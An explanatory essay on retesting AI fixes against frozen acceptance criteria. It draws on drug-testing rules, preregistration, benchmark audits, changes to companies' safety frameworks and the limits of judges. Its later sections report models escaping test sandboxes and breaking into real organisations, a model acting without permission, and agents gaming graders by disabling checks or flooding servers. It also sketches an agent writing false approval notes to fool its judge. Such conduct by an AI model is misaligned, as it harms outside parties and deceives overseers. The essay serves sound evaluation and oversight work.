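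The office agent's overall failure rate is an average too. If five departments use the agent equally, and it fails 0.2% of the time in four of them and 4% of the time in sales, its overall rate is 0.96%. The company could truthfully report a rate below 1% while the sales staff had a serious problem. If the rate in each department matters, the developers have to include it in the criterion before the retest.

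A firm can sometimes release a batch after a failed result. In another of the FDA's examples, the first test gives 89.5%, just below the limit of 90%, and seven retests give between 98.8% and 99.1%. The laboratory finds no error, and production records show nothing unusual. The manufacturing process has a good history, and other tests of the batch are consistent with the seven passes. The quality unit might then conclude that the first result did not reflect the quality of the batch and release it. The firm would still have to follow up on whatever went wrong in the laboratory.

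The seven retests are convincing because they lie within 0.3 percentage points of each other and more than nine points above the first result, a gap too large to be ordinary variation in the measurement. A pass or fail from the office agent carries much less information. Passing seven reruns doesn't show that a failure was a fluke, because an agent that fails a scenario 20% of the time would still pass all seven 21% of the time.

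### The Barr case, and an objection to it

The best-known legal case on this subject is the US government's suit against Barr Laboratories, which the company lost in 1993. The company's handling of failed results was one of several issues. According to *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007), an article in the trade journal BioPharm International, the ruling led to a requirement that laboratories start an investigation before retesting. The judge also suggested that seven passing results were needed to overcome one failure, and a number of companies made this a rule. The article rejects the rule as having no scientific foundation, because the right number depends on how much the product and the test vary. The FDA's later draft guidance did not include it.

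*A History of the OOS Problem* condemns testing into compliance but criticises the court and the FDA too. If a specification covers two standard deviations on either side of the average, about 5% of results from a good product will fall outside it by chance. The article argues that retesting is the obvious way to find out whether this has happened. Requiring an investigation first creates extra work and tempts laboratories to keep blaming their own mistakes, which can itself become a way of testing into compliance.

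The objection has some force, because requiring an explanation for every chance failure encourages people to invent one. Developers can avoid this by planning a larger test that allows a few failures.

### Where the comparison with drugs ends

If a drug laboratory retests a failed batch and it passes, the firm has to explain the difference, because both results are about the same material. An AI model that has been fixed is a new product. Its pass doesn't contradict the old version's failure, so the developers don't need to find an error in the old test before they test the new version.

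The drug rules therefore apply most directly when developers rerun an unchanged system, but they should also apply when the change is only an excuse for another run. If developers replace "must not" with "may not" in the agent's instructions and call it a new version, they are in practice testing the same agent again. The limit on the number of attempts applies even when every version is really different.

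A drug firm that confirms a batch has failed must investigate other batches that may share the fault, even if it has already rejected the first one. This rule applies equally well to a new product. If the office agent fails because of a badly written instruction, the developers should check every other agent that uses the same instruction.

### A plan that is hard to move

The most basic safeguard is a written plan, dated and frozen before the first run. For the office agent, the plan has to fix the five parts of the acceptance criterion, as well as the version of the agent, the harness, the step limit, the version of the LLM judge and the judge's instructions. It also needs a rule for broken runs and another for runs in which the agent tampers with the test. The judge has to be fixed because updating it can change the failure rate as much as a new scoring rule can, even if the written criterion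 stays the same.

To prove that the plan hasn't changed, the developers can send a cryptographic hash of the file to someone outside the team before the test. The hash is a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes, so anyone can later recalculate it from the published plan and check that it matches. The scenarios can stay secret until after the test because the hash doesn't reveal the file's contents.

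A separate person or organisation with nothing to lose if the fix fails should hold the scenarios, run the retest and announce the result. In a small company, this might be a colleague from another team.

An outside organisation isn't automatically independent. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A company that wants an independent retest could agree in advance to let the tester publish a failure.

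The plan should also state how many attempts the developers have and what happens after the last one. Otherwise, a failed retest only leads to a discussion about the next retest. Under the drug rules, the firm has to reject or hold the batch. For the office agent, the equivalent would be to keep the old restrictions in place, or to let the agent write drafts but not send them.

Finally, the developers should publish every attempt, including any they abandoned halfway. For the office agent, a complete record could be this short: "The plan allowed two attempts of 1,000 runs, with at most three failures in each. Fix A failed 12 times and we rejected it. Fix B failed twice and we accepted it." A reader who saw only the result for fix B could not tell how many attempts came before it.

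### Does writing the plan first change the results?

Researchers in medicine and psychology call this preregistration. They publish their main measure and analysis plan before they collect or examine the data. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance. Ordinary treatment also improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

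*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found a similar difference in psychology by comparing 152 ordinary papers with 71 Registered Reports. For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the Registered Reports. The frozen plan shouldn't be credited with the whole gap, because researchers may choose this format for ideas they already doubt, and it also removes the pressure to find something publishable.

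Registration is much less effective if nobody compares the plan with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had left out planned measures or added new ones without saying so. The researchers wrote to the journals about all 58, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. All of this evidence comes from tests of treatments and hypotheses, so it can't show how much a frozen plan would change the results of AI retests. But it suggests that somebody other than the developers should check the published result against the plan.

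### Changes agreed before the test

For medical devices that use AI, a regulator can do that checking, and it can start before the change exists. Manufacturers normally need a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them agree on certain changes with the FDA in advance. Under the FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they might bring. If the FDA approves the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

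In the December 2024 version, which the current one replaced, the FDA recommended a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own tests, with acceptance criteria and statistical methods fixed in advance. It also said that the manufacturer should keep test data separate from the data used to train and tune the model, and explain how it prevents access to the test data. The manufacturer should compare each new version of the device with both the original and the previous version.

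The plan should also commit the manufacturer that, if a change fails testing, it will record the failure and not make the change. The manufacturer may test again only if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan itself. Like the drug laboratory's exception for its own errors, this exception can tempt the manufacturer to find a convenient cause.

A manufacturer can move the criterion, but the process is slow. To change an approved plan, it generally has to submit the new version to the FDA for review. If it makes a significant change to the device without following the plan, it will probably need a new application for that change, and selling the changed device without one can be illegal.

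These plans suit changes that a manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining a model on more patients or adapting it to a new scanner. A fix for an unexpected failure is harder to describe in advance, but developers can still specify what it has to achieve. The office agent's developers could agree with the company's security department now that any future fix for unauthorised messages must meet the 1% criterion on scenarios that the department holds, and that only the department can change the criterion.

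## When is it right to change the criteria?

If only the security department can change the office agent's criterion, it needs a way to decide when to agree to a change. Always refusing would stop developers from changing the criterion to suit a result, but it would also preserve any mistakes made in writing the criterion before the first run, and such mistakes are common in AI tests.

### Tests that contain errors

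SWE-bench Pro is a widely used coding benchmark in which a model adds a feature to a real software project and must then pass hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as the replacement for an older benchmark. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

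An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

Some hidden tests fail correct work because they demand details that the instructions never mention, and others check too little and pass incomplete work. The agents judged only 72.6% of the tasks sound and the engineers only 65.9%, but the best model passed 80.3%, so it must have passed some broken ones. Weak tests may explain this, and so may copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models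 took solutions from the projects' histories.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a similar fault. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised new scores once people had checked them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records the result, published on 12 June. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts as reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

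Errors like these may do little harm to a ranking, but they can make a fixed pass mark meaningless. Suppose that in 30 of the office agent's 1,000 scenarios, the user had approved the message in an earlier email that the scenario's author overlooked. A flawless agent would send all 30 messages and get a 3% failure rate. To meet the 1% criterion, the developers would have to train it to withhold messages that users had approved.

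### Thresholds that began as guesses

The office agent's 1% limit on unauthorised messages isn't based on the harm they do, so it may be too lax for messages to customers and needlessly strict for notes between colleagues.

AI companies have had this problem with much more serious risks. In 2023, Anthropic set capability levels at which its models would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says those levels are far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue from those tests that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models become available before such trials finish.

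### Learning what to count by grading

People may also not know what they want until they see some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models produce automatic checks for GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. The model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described them. The participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which they could edit. They then marked answers as good or bad, and EvalGen selected the checks that agreed best with their marks.

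Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They added criteria when they met new kinds of bad answer and reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag #Nike into "Nike" and had to decide whether to allow it. This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

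Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely settle their criteria before grading outputs. They doubt that more time would have helped, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and one small task that was new to them. The office agent's developers have already read 59 failures. They can also work out much of their criteria before they freeze the plan, by grading outputs that won't be in the retest. One participant in the study wished the tool had made everybody look at 20 examples first.

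The study can't show whether the later criteria were better. The two participants who changed their rule from "all" to "most" may have realised that the first version was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. A developer whose fix has just failed would want to make the same change.

Later work leaves this question open. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compares criteria that people wrote before and after seeing a model's outputs. Experts started with detailed criteria based on their knowledge, but both experts and lay users adapted and added to their criteria after seeing the outputs. The paper raises the question of how much of this was real drift and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs. It presents the change as more worrying in experts, who might let their likes and dislikes override their knowledge.

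Practice doesn't necessarily make graders more accurate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who graded chatbot answers became more familiar with the criteria over the first two rounds, but not necessarily better at applying them. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but tended to trust an answer based on how many sources it had rather than whether they were authentic or relevant.

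Loosening a criterion needs much closer scrutiny than adding one. An added criterion makes the test harder to pass, so developers who want a pass have no selfish reason to add it.

### Five conditions for a change

After a failed retest, a change to the criterion is legitimate if it meets five conditions:

1. The reason for the change would hold whatever the result had been.
2. Someone without a stake in the result approves it.
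3. The testers rescore both the old system and the new one.
4. The earlier verdict stays on record.
5. The fix then faces new data under the new rule.

If a reason for changing the criteria is valid regardless of the result, it must apply to passes as well as failures. If OpenAI had corrected only the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Pro, scores could only have gone up. The approver can guard against such one-sided changes by considering the request before learning the result, or by examining a mixture of cases without knowing which ones the agent passed.

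The approver needs to have no stake in the result, because even honest people who want a pass find the arguments for it convincing. OpenAI audited a benchmark on which its own models compete. It also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. These facts are a reason to want approval from somebody with no competing model, though they don't show that either correction was wrong.

If testers rescore only the new system, a change in the scoring rule can look like an improvement in the system. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a study in which people rated research ideas in two waves and their standards shifted in between. To correct for this shift, the researchers had participants rate the same control ideas both times, then subtracted the change in each person's control ratings from that person's ratings of the new AI ideas.

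LLM judges can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on telling a changed judge from a changed system, simulates an unannounced change in scoring policy by instructing the same judge model to be stricter and to choose the lower score in borderline cases. A system's scores could fall under that judge even if the system stayed the same. Epoch dealt with this on FrontierMath by rescoring a selection of notable older models on the corrected problems.

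Rescoring also shows whether the new rule has affected the judge's labels. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment on 1,000 conversations about health, in which researchers kept the answers the same but reversed the meaning of the grading criterion. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases with answers from the model Gemma and 32.2% with answers from Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty. Still, developers who rewrite a sentence in the judge's instructions can't assume that its labels will change to match.

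If the earlier verdict stays on record, readers can see that the criteria changed after a failure and judge the reason. In drug testing, too, a failed result stands unless the laboratory finds a cause. Epoch has kept the first version of FrontierMath available, so anyone can compare it with the second.

The fix needs to be retested on new data because the developers wrote the new rule while looking at the old outputs and may have fitted it to them. But retesting on new data won't reveal that a rule is too lax. If the limit rose from 1% to 2%, a mediocre fix would probably pass on new scenarios too. The only safeguards against this are a sound reason for the change and an independent approver.

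Making the criteria stricter requires less formal process than loosening them. If graders discover that the office agent has been hiding messages in calendar invitations, the company should hold back the fix at once and work out the exact wording of the new criterion later.

### Two requests from the office agent's developers

Suppose the fixed agent fails 12 of 1,000 fresh scenarios, but the criterion allows only four failures. The developers report that some scenarios are mislabelled because an earlier email had approved the message. The security department asks another team to check all 1,000 scenarios without seeing the results, and the team finds 20 with this error. The agent sent the approved message in nine of them, which the testers wrongly counted as failures, and withheld it in the other 11, which they wrongly counted as passes.

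The department should permit this change. The labels would have been wrong even if the agent had passed, and the team that found them had no stake in the result. Without the 20 scenarios, the fixed agent has 3 failures in 980 runs, and the unfixed agent, which ran on the same scenarios, has 46 failures instead of 60. The fix's failure under the original labels stays on the record.

The fix is then tested on 1,000 new scenarios, whose labels the other team has already checked. Because this is a second attempt, the department allows three failures instead of four. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would then have at most about a 4% chance of passing at least one of the two tests. A fix with a true rate of 0.3% would pass the second test about 65% of the time, so the developers might prefer to pay for a larger test.

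Now suppose the labels are correct, and the developers instead ask to stop counting a reply as a failure when it is copied to one person too many. This change would leave exactly four failures. The developers argue that an extra recipient rarely does harm.

The developers may be right that an extra recipient doesn't matter, but the department should refuse to change the rule for this fix. The developers settled the question when they wrote the scoring rule, and the retest has taught them nothing new about it. They probably wouldn't have raised it if the agent had failed three times. If the staff whose messages went astray agree with the developers, the department can change the rule for the next fix, before anyone tests it.

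### Anthropic's dropped pledge

AI companies also have to decide when to change the rules they publish for releasing whole models, and they usually approve the changes themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

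Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now publishes goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a separate list of safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Anthropic blames the ambiguous levels, slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but it says this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

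The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic has broken its commitments. Some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

Anthropic's reasons don't all support the same change. If the levels are ambiguous, Anthropic could define them more clearly or act well before it reaches them, and still keep the pause. The argument from competition is about what to do when safeguards fall short, not about how good they must be. In the office example, the company would keep its 1% limit but release an agent at 1.3% because a rival's agent was no better. That would be more honest than raising the limit to 2%, provided the company published the gap. Anthropic has promised that its risk reports will address the gaps between its own measures and its recommendations for the industry.

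The timing also counts in Anthropic's favour, since it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels and not in response to a failed test. But Anthropic also benefits from the change it made. The new policy requires outside experts to review the risk reports in certain circumstances, but in February those circumstances did not yet apply to any of Anthropic's models. The changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

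### OpenAI before and after Hugging Face

OpenAI relaxed its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent set of rules, in April 2025. It had previously said that it wouldn't release any model with more than a "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. Before adjusting its requirements because of a rival, OpenAI said it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

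In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blogger ailabwatch found the new version clearer but objected that its sections on safeguards generally don't specify the level of assurance required. OpenAI could then accept weaker evidence that a safeguard works without changing the framework.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered every training and evaluation run in which models could use tools. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and has promised to revise the framework.

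This resembles what participants in Shankar and colleagues' study did when they added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad answer. The new rules delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, including through a two-week pause in one kind of training, so they are unlikely to be an excuse for passing a model. But the requirement for "stronger evidence" has no numerical threshold, and outsiders can't check whether a model has met it.

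One of the new rules is more precise and gives staff 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert from the monitoring system is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a flaw in the network settings. The system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was of the highest priority, that is far longer than the rule appears to allow.

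Business Today also reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring in place. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident. The September incident is better evidence that the monitoring detects escapes, because it was a new case.

It is less clear who inside OpenAI has the authority to hold a model to these rules. OpenAI said it would take its review of the incident to its Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

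On 29 October, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI said current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI has therefore not lowered this standard to fit its models. But a score against the old version can't be compared with a score against the new one unless OpenAI tests the same model on both.

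### A model that missed the bar

OpenAI had strong reasons to loosen its criteria for GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October but shelved it on the eve of its developer conference. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched a competing model the same day. Astra was also more persistent than earlier models, so OpenAI could have called it an improvement overall.

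OpenAI treated staying within scope and reporting honestly as requirements that greater persistence couldn't offset. According to Mint, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without asking for permission in tests and used external tools when this was unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The press reports contain no threshold or failure rate, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had set the bar before the tests.

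OpenAI plans to train the underlying model further for later versions of GPT-6, which it can retest. If it revises its alignment tests before then, perhaps to match the new Model Spec, it should also run the shelved version on the revised tests.

### What the companies' frameworks can prove

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the published frameworks of 12 AI companies in December 2025. They wanted each framework to set a measurable level of danger and a measurable level of effectiveness that safeguards must meet once a model reaches that danger level. They also wanted the company to explain why safeguards that effective would keep the remaining risk below the most it is willing to accept.

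The median framework scored 18% against 65 weighted criteria, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34%. The median for risk treatment, which covers safeguards, was 21%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without a definition of acceptable risk and other basic inputs, companies may be unable to demonstrate that their thresholds and mitigations are appropriate. For example, a company might prove that a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests but have no way to show that 95% is enough.

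They also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly justifying the change. Unless a company publishes a changelog with reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it adapted sensibly or backed away from its commitments. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry as each company points to another's release to justify its own.

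The scores rate what companies have written, not what they do, and the criteria come from an earlier proposal by one of the study's authors. The assessment also predates Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's changes after Hugging Face. But a framework that combined the best practice of all 12 companies would score 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may give companies a reason to keep their criteria vague, because violations of precise criteria are easier to prove.

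## What must an automated acceptance chain show before it can decide alone?

A faulty acceptance process lets bad fixes through even when its criterion is sound and was frozen before the test. Before developers let an automated acceptance chain decide alone, they should put known failures through every part of it and confirm that it rejects them. They also need to know how often its judge misses a failure, and that figure goes out of date when the agent, the judge or the scenarios change.

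Losses at each link of the chain compound. Suppose the office agent's test scenarios cover 90% of the unauthorised messages it would send in real use, the test environment records 95% of those, and the judge recognises 80% of the recorded ones. The chain then counts only 68% of the failures, so a true failure rate of 1.4% would be measured as about 0.96%, just under the 1% limit.

### Scenarios and runs that test nothing

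Runs that end before the agent could send anything still count as passes. If a quarter of the office agent's runs end early because the calendar tool returns an error, a true failure rate of 1.2% looks like 0.9%. The problem is visible in the transcripts but not in the pass rate. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that the UK's AI Security Institute increasingly supplements its pass rates with transcript analysis. The office agent's chain should count a run as a pass only if the agent reached the point where it could have sent the message.

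A whole set of scenarios can also stop showing differences between versions. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a chain that decided on internal releases of a marketing assistant. In each of 38 runs over four weeks, the chain compared five scores with fixed thresholds, then promoted the version, held it for human review or rolled it back. The bank of test questions grew from 59 to 133, and the assistant's success rate fell slightly. Maiorano attributes the fall to harder questions, which is plausible, but the assistant may also have got worse. Scoring the original 59 questions separately in every run would have shown whether it had.

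The safety score in that study changed only when the question list changed. It was 97% in all nine runs with 59 questions, 97% in all nine with 86, 98% in all four with 88 and 96% in all eight with 106. The overall success rate varied between the same runs. Perhaps the assistant failed the same few safety questions every time. But such a score can't help anyone choose between versions, and nobody has shown that it would fall if the assistant became unsafe.

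### Test environments with hidden faults

In 2026, several AI companies learned that a test environment they relied on did not match its description. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet from or through a third party's test environment and broke into three organisations' real systems. According to a commentary in SC Media, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs to find these cases, and at least two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusion.

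OpenAI disclosed a similar problem with tests run by the security firm Irregular, which had meant to isolate the tests from the internet but misconfigured the environment. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access. Irregular had also invented a target company whose name matched the domain of a real website. Semafor reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. Results from competing companies can therefore contain the same error if the companies use the same evaluator.

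Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that these evaluations usually have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours and that parameters often differ between experiments. Both make it easier to overlook a wrong setting. Semafor reports that the firm has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, although the firm's own account describes controlled access as sometimes critical for realism.

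The office agent's test environment could hide failures or let them affect real people. If the test mail server silently discards messages to unknown addresses, and the chain counts only messages that arrive, the agent's failure rate will look too low. If an invented customer's address belongs to a real person, the test will send that person unauthorised messages.

Developers can find many such faults by running cases whose result they already know. Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation* describes a tool that scores a known correct solution and treats anything below a perfect score as a possible misconfiguration. An earlier change to Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, had made many evaluations impossible to solve.

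A safety retest needs a known bad case as well. The office agent's developers can write two simple scripts, one that sends an unauthorised message in every scenario and one that sends only authorised messages. The first should fail all 1,000 times and the second should never fail. Neither script needs a language model, so the developers can run both before every retest.

Some faults will still surface months later. The SC Media commentary recommends keeping a dated record of each run, including the environment version, the actual network access, the targets, and the settings of the model and its safeguards. A company that discovers a fault in March can then work out which fixes it accepted on bad evidence in January.

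### Agents that game the grader

An agent can also get a passing grade by exploiting the grader. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describe two kinds of cheating that the centre found in its past evaluations. In solution contamination, a model finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

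| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Solution contamination | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Solution contamination | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on vulnerable servers) | Grader gaming | At least 4.8% |

On CVE-Bench, a model has to attack a server through a specific vulnerability, but the grader checks only for the effect, such as a server that no longer responds. CAISI found that GPT-4o had overwhelmed a server with random data instead of exploiting the vulnerability. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had to fix a bug that triggered an internal check, and it disabled the check instead of fixing the bug.

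Even the small rates matter here because the office agent's limit is only 1%. A false-pass rate of 0.2% would use up a fifth of that limit, and a rate of 4.8% would make the result meaningless. Failed attempts at cheating were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, though none succeeded. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a more capable one may succeed.

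The method behind the figures is useful for any acceptance chain. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three reviewer models read each transcript and rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful cheat. It treats the rates as lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewers became more reliable when they knew the intended solution and whether the agent had succeeded. Clearer rules for the agents also reduced false alarms. CAISI also suggests using scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about.

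The office agent could mislead its judge without changing the scoring code. If it falsely writes "as you approved this morning" in its notes, a judge that relies on those notes may treat the message as approved. The judge should instead get the list of messages the user approved and the mail server's own record of what the agent sent.

### How judge errors change the failure rate

Even with honest transcripts, a judge makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some failures, and it wrongly flags some good runs. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *d* the share of failures that the judge detects and *a* the share of good runs that it flags, its false alarm rate. The judge then flags *dp* of all runs correctly and *a*(1 − *p*) wrongly:

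observed rate = *dp* + *a*(1 − *p*)

Moving *a* to the left leaves observed rate − *a* = (*d* − *a*)*p*, which gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

A judge that misses half of all failures and raises no false alarms makes a true failure rate of 2% look like 1%. One that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good runs makes a true rate of 1% look like 2.78%, because it adds 1.98 percentage points of false alarms to the 0.8 points of real failures it catches. The correction recovers the true rate, since (2.78 − 2) / (80 − 2) is 1%.

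The correction can be very imprecise. Suppose the developers estimated the false alarm rate by having the judge grade 1,000 runs that people had confirmed as good, and it flagged 20. The 95% interval for the false alarm rate then runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 2%.

Reading the flagged runs is a better way to deal with false alarms. In a retest of 1,000 runs, this judge flags about 28. People can sort these into eight real failures and 20 false alarms in an afternoon. They would have to read the other 972 runs to find the two failures the judge missed.

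The two kinds of error also have opposite effects on the decision. The office agent's retest has 1,000 runs and allows four failures. If the chain treats every flag as a failure, a fix has these chances of passing:

| Judge | Fix with a true rate of 1% | Fix with a true rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 3% | 95% |
| Misses 20% of failures | 10% | 98% |
| Misses 50% of failures | 44% | Over 99% |
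| Misses none, flags 0.5% of good runs | Under 1% | 17% |
| Misses none, flags 2% of good runs | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Missed failures lead to false acceptances, and false alarms lead to false rejections. A chain that accepts fixes without human review therefore needs, above all, a low miss rate. Some false alarms are acceptable if a person checks the flagged runs before the developers abandon a fix.

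### Agreement can hide missed failures

Developers often validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. When failures are rare, agreement is very weak evidence of whether the judge can find them. Suppose people have found 10 failures in 1,000 runs, and three judges grade the same runs.

| Judge | Failures caught | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 10 | 99.0% | 0 |
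| Catches half, no false alarms | 5 of 10 | 99.5% | 0.66 |
| Catches 80%, flags 2% of good runs | 8 of 10 | 97.8% | 0.41 |

The judge that catches the most failures agrees with people least often, while one that never flags anything agrees with them 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The judge that passes everything scores 0, but the one that misses half of all failures still scores higher than the one that misses a fifth. Developers should therefore report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately.

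### Why it takes 59 seeded failures

A good agent produces very few failures, so the developers have to measure the judge's detection rate on seeded failures. The same zero-failure formula that sets the number of clean runs applies here. The judge has to catch all of 59 independent seeded failures before the developers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of failures, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If it misses one, they need 93 seeded failures in total, and if it misses two, they need 124. Catching ten out of ten shows only that the miss rate is below about 26%, at the same confidence level.

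This standard fits the office agent's retest. A judge that misses more than 5% of failures has less than a 5% chance of catching all 59. With a judge that misses 5% or fewer, a fix with a true failure rate of 1% passes the retest at most about 4% of the time. Either way, such a fix has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. But a judge that caught all 59 by luck will keep missing failures in later retests until someone tests it again.

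Even a good judge may fail this test. One that misses only 1% of failures has a 55% chance of catching all 59, so the developers may prefer to plan for a test on 93 failures that allows one miss.

The calculation assumes that the seeded failures are as hard to spot as real ones. The agent's 59 original failures are a poor choice if the judge found them, because it will probably catch most of them again. Staff complaints and failures that people found by reading full transcripts are better sources. Someone can also edit a good transcript so that the agent copies one person too many, though a clumsy edit is easier to notice than a natural mistake.

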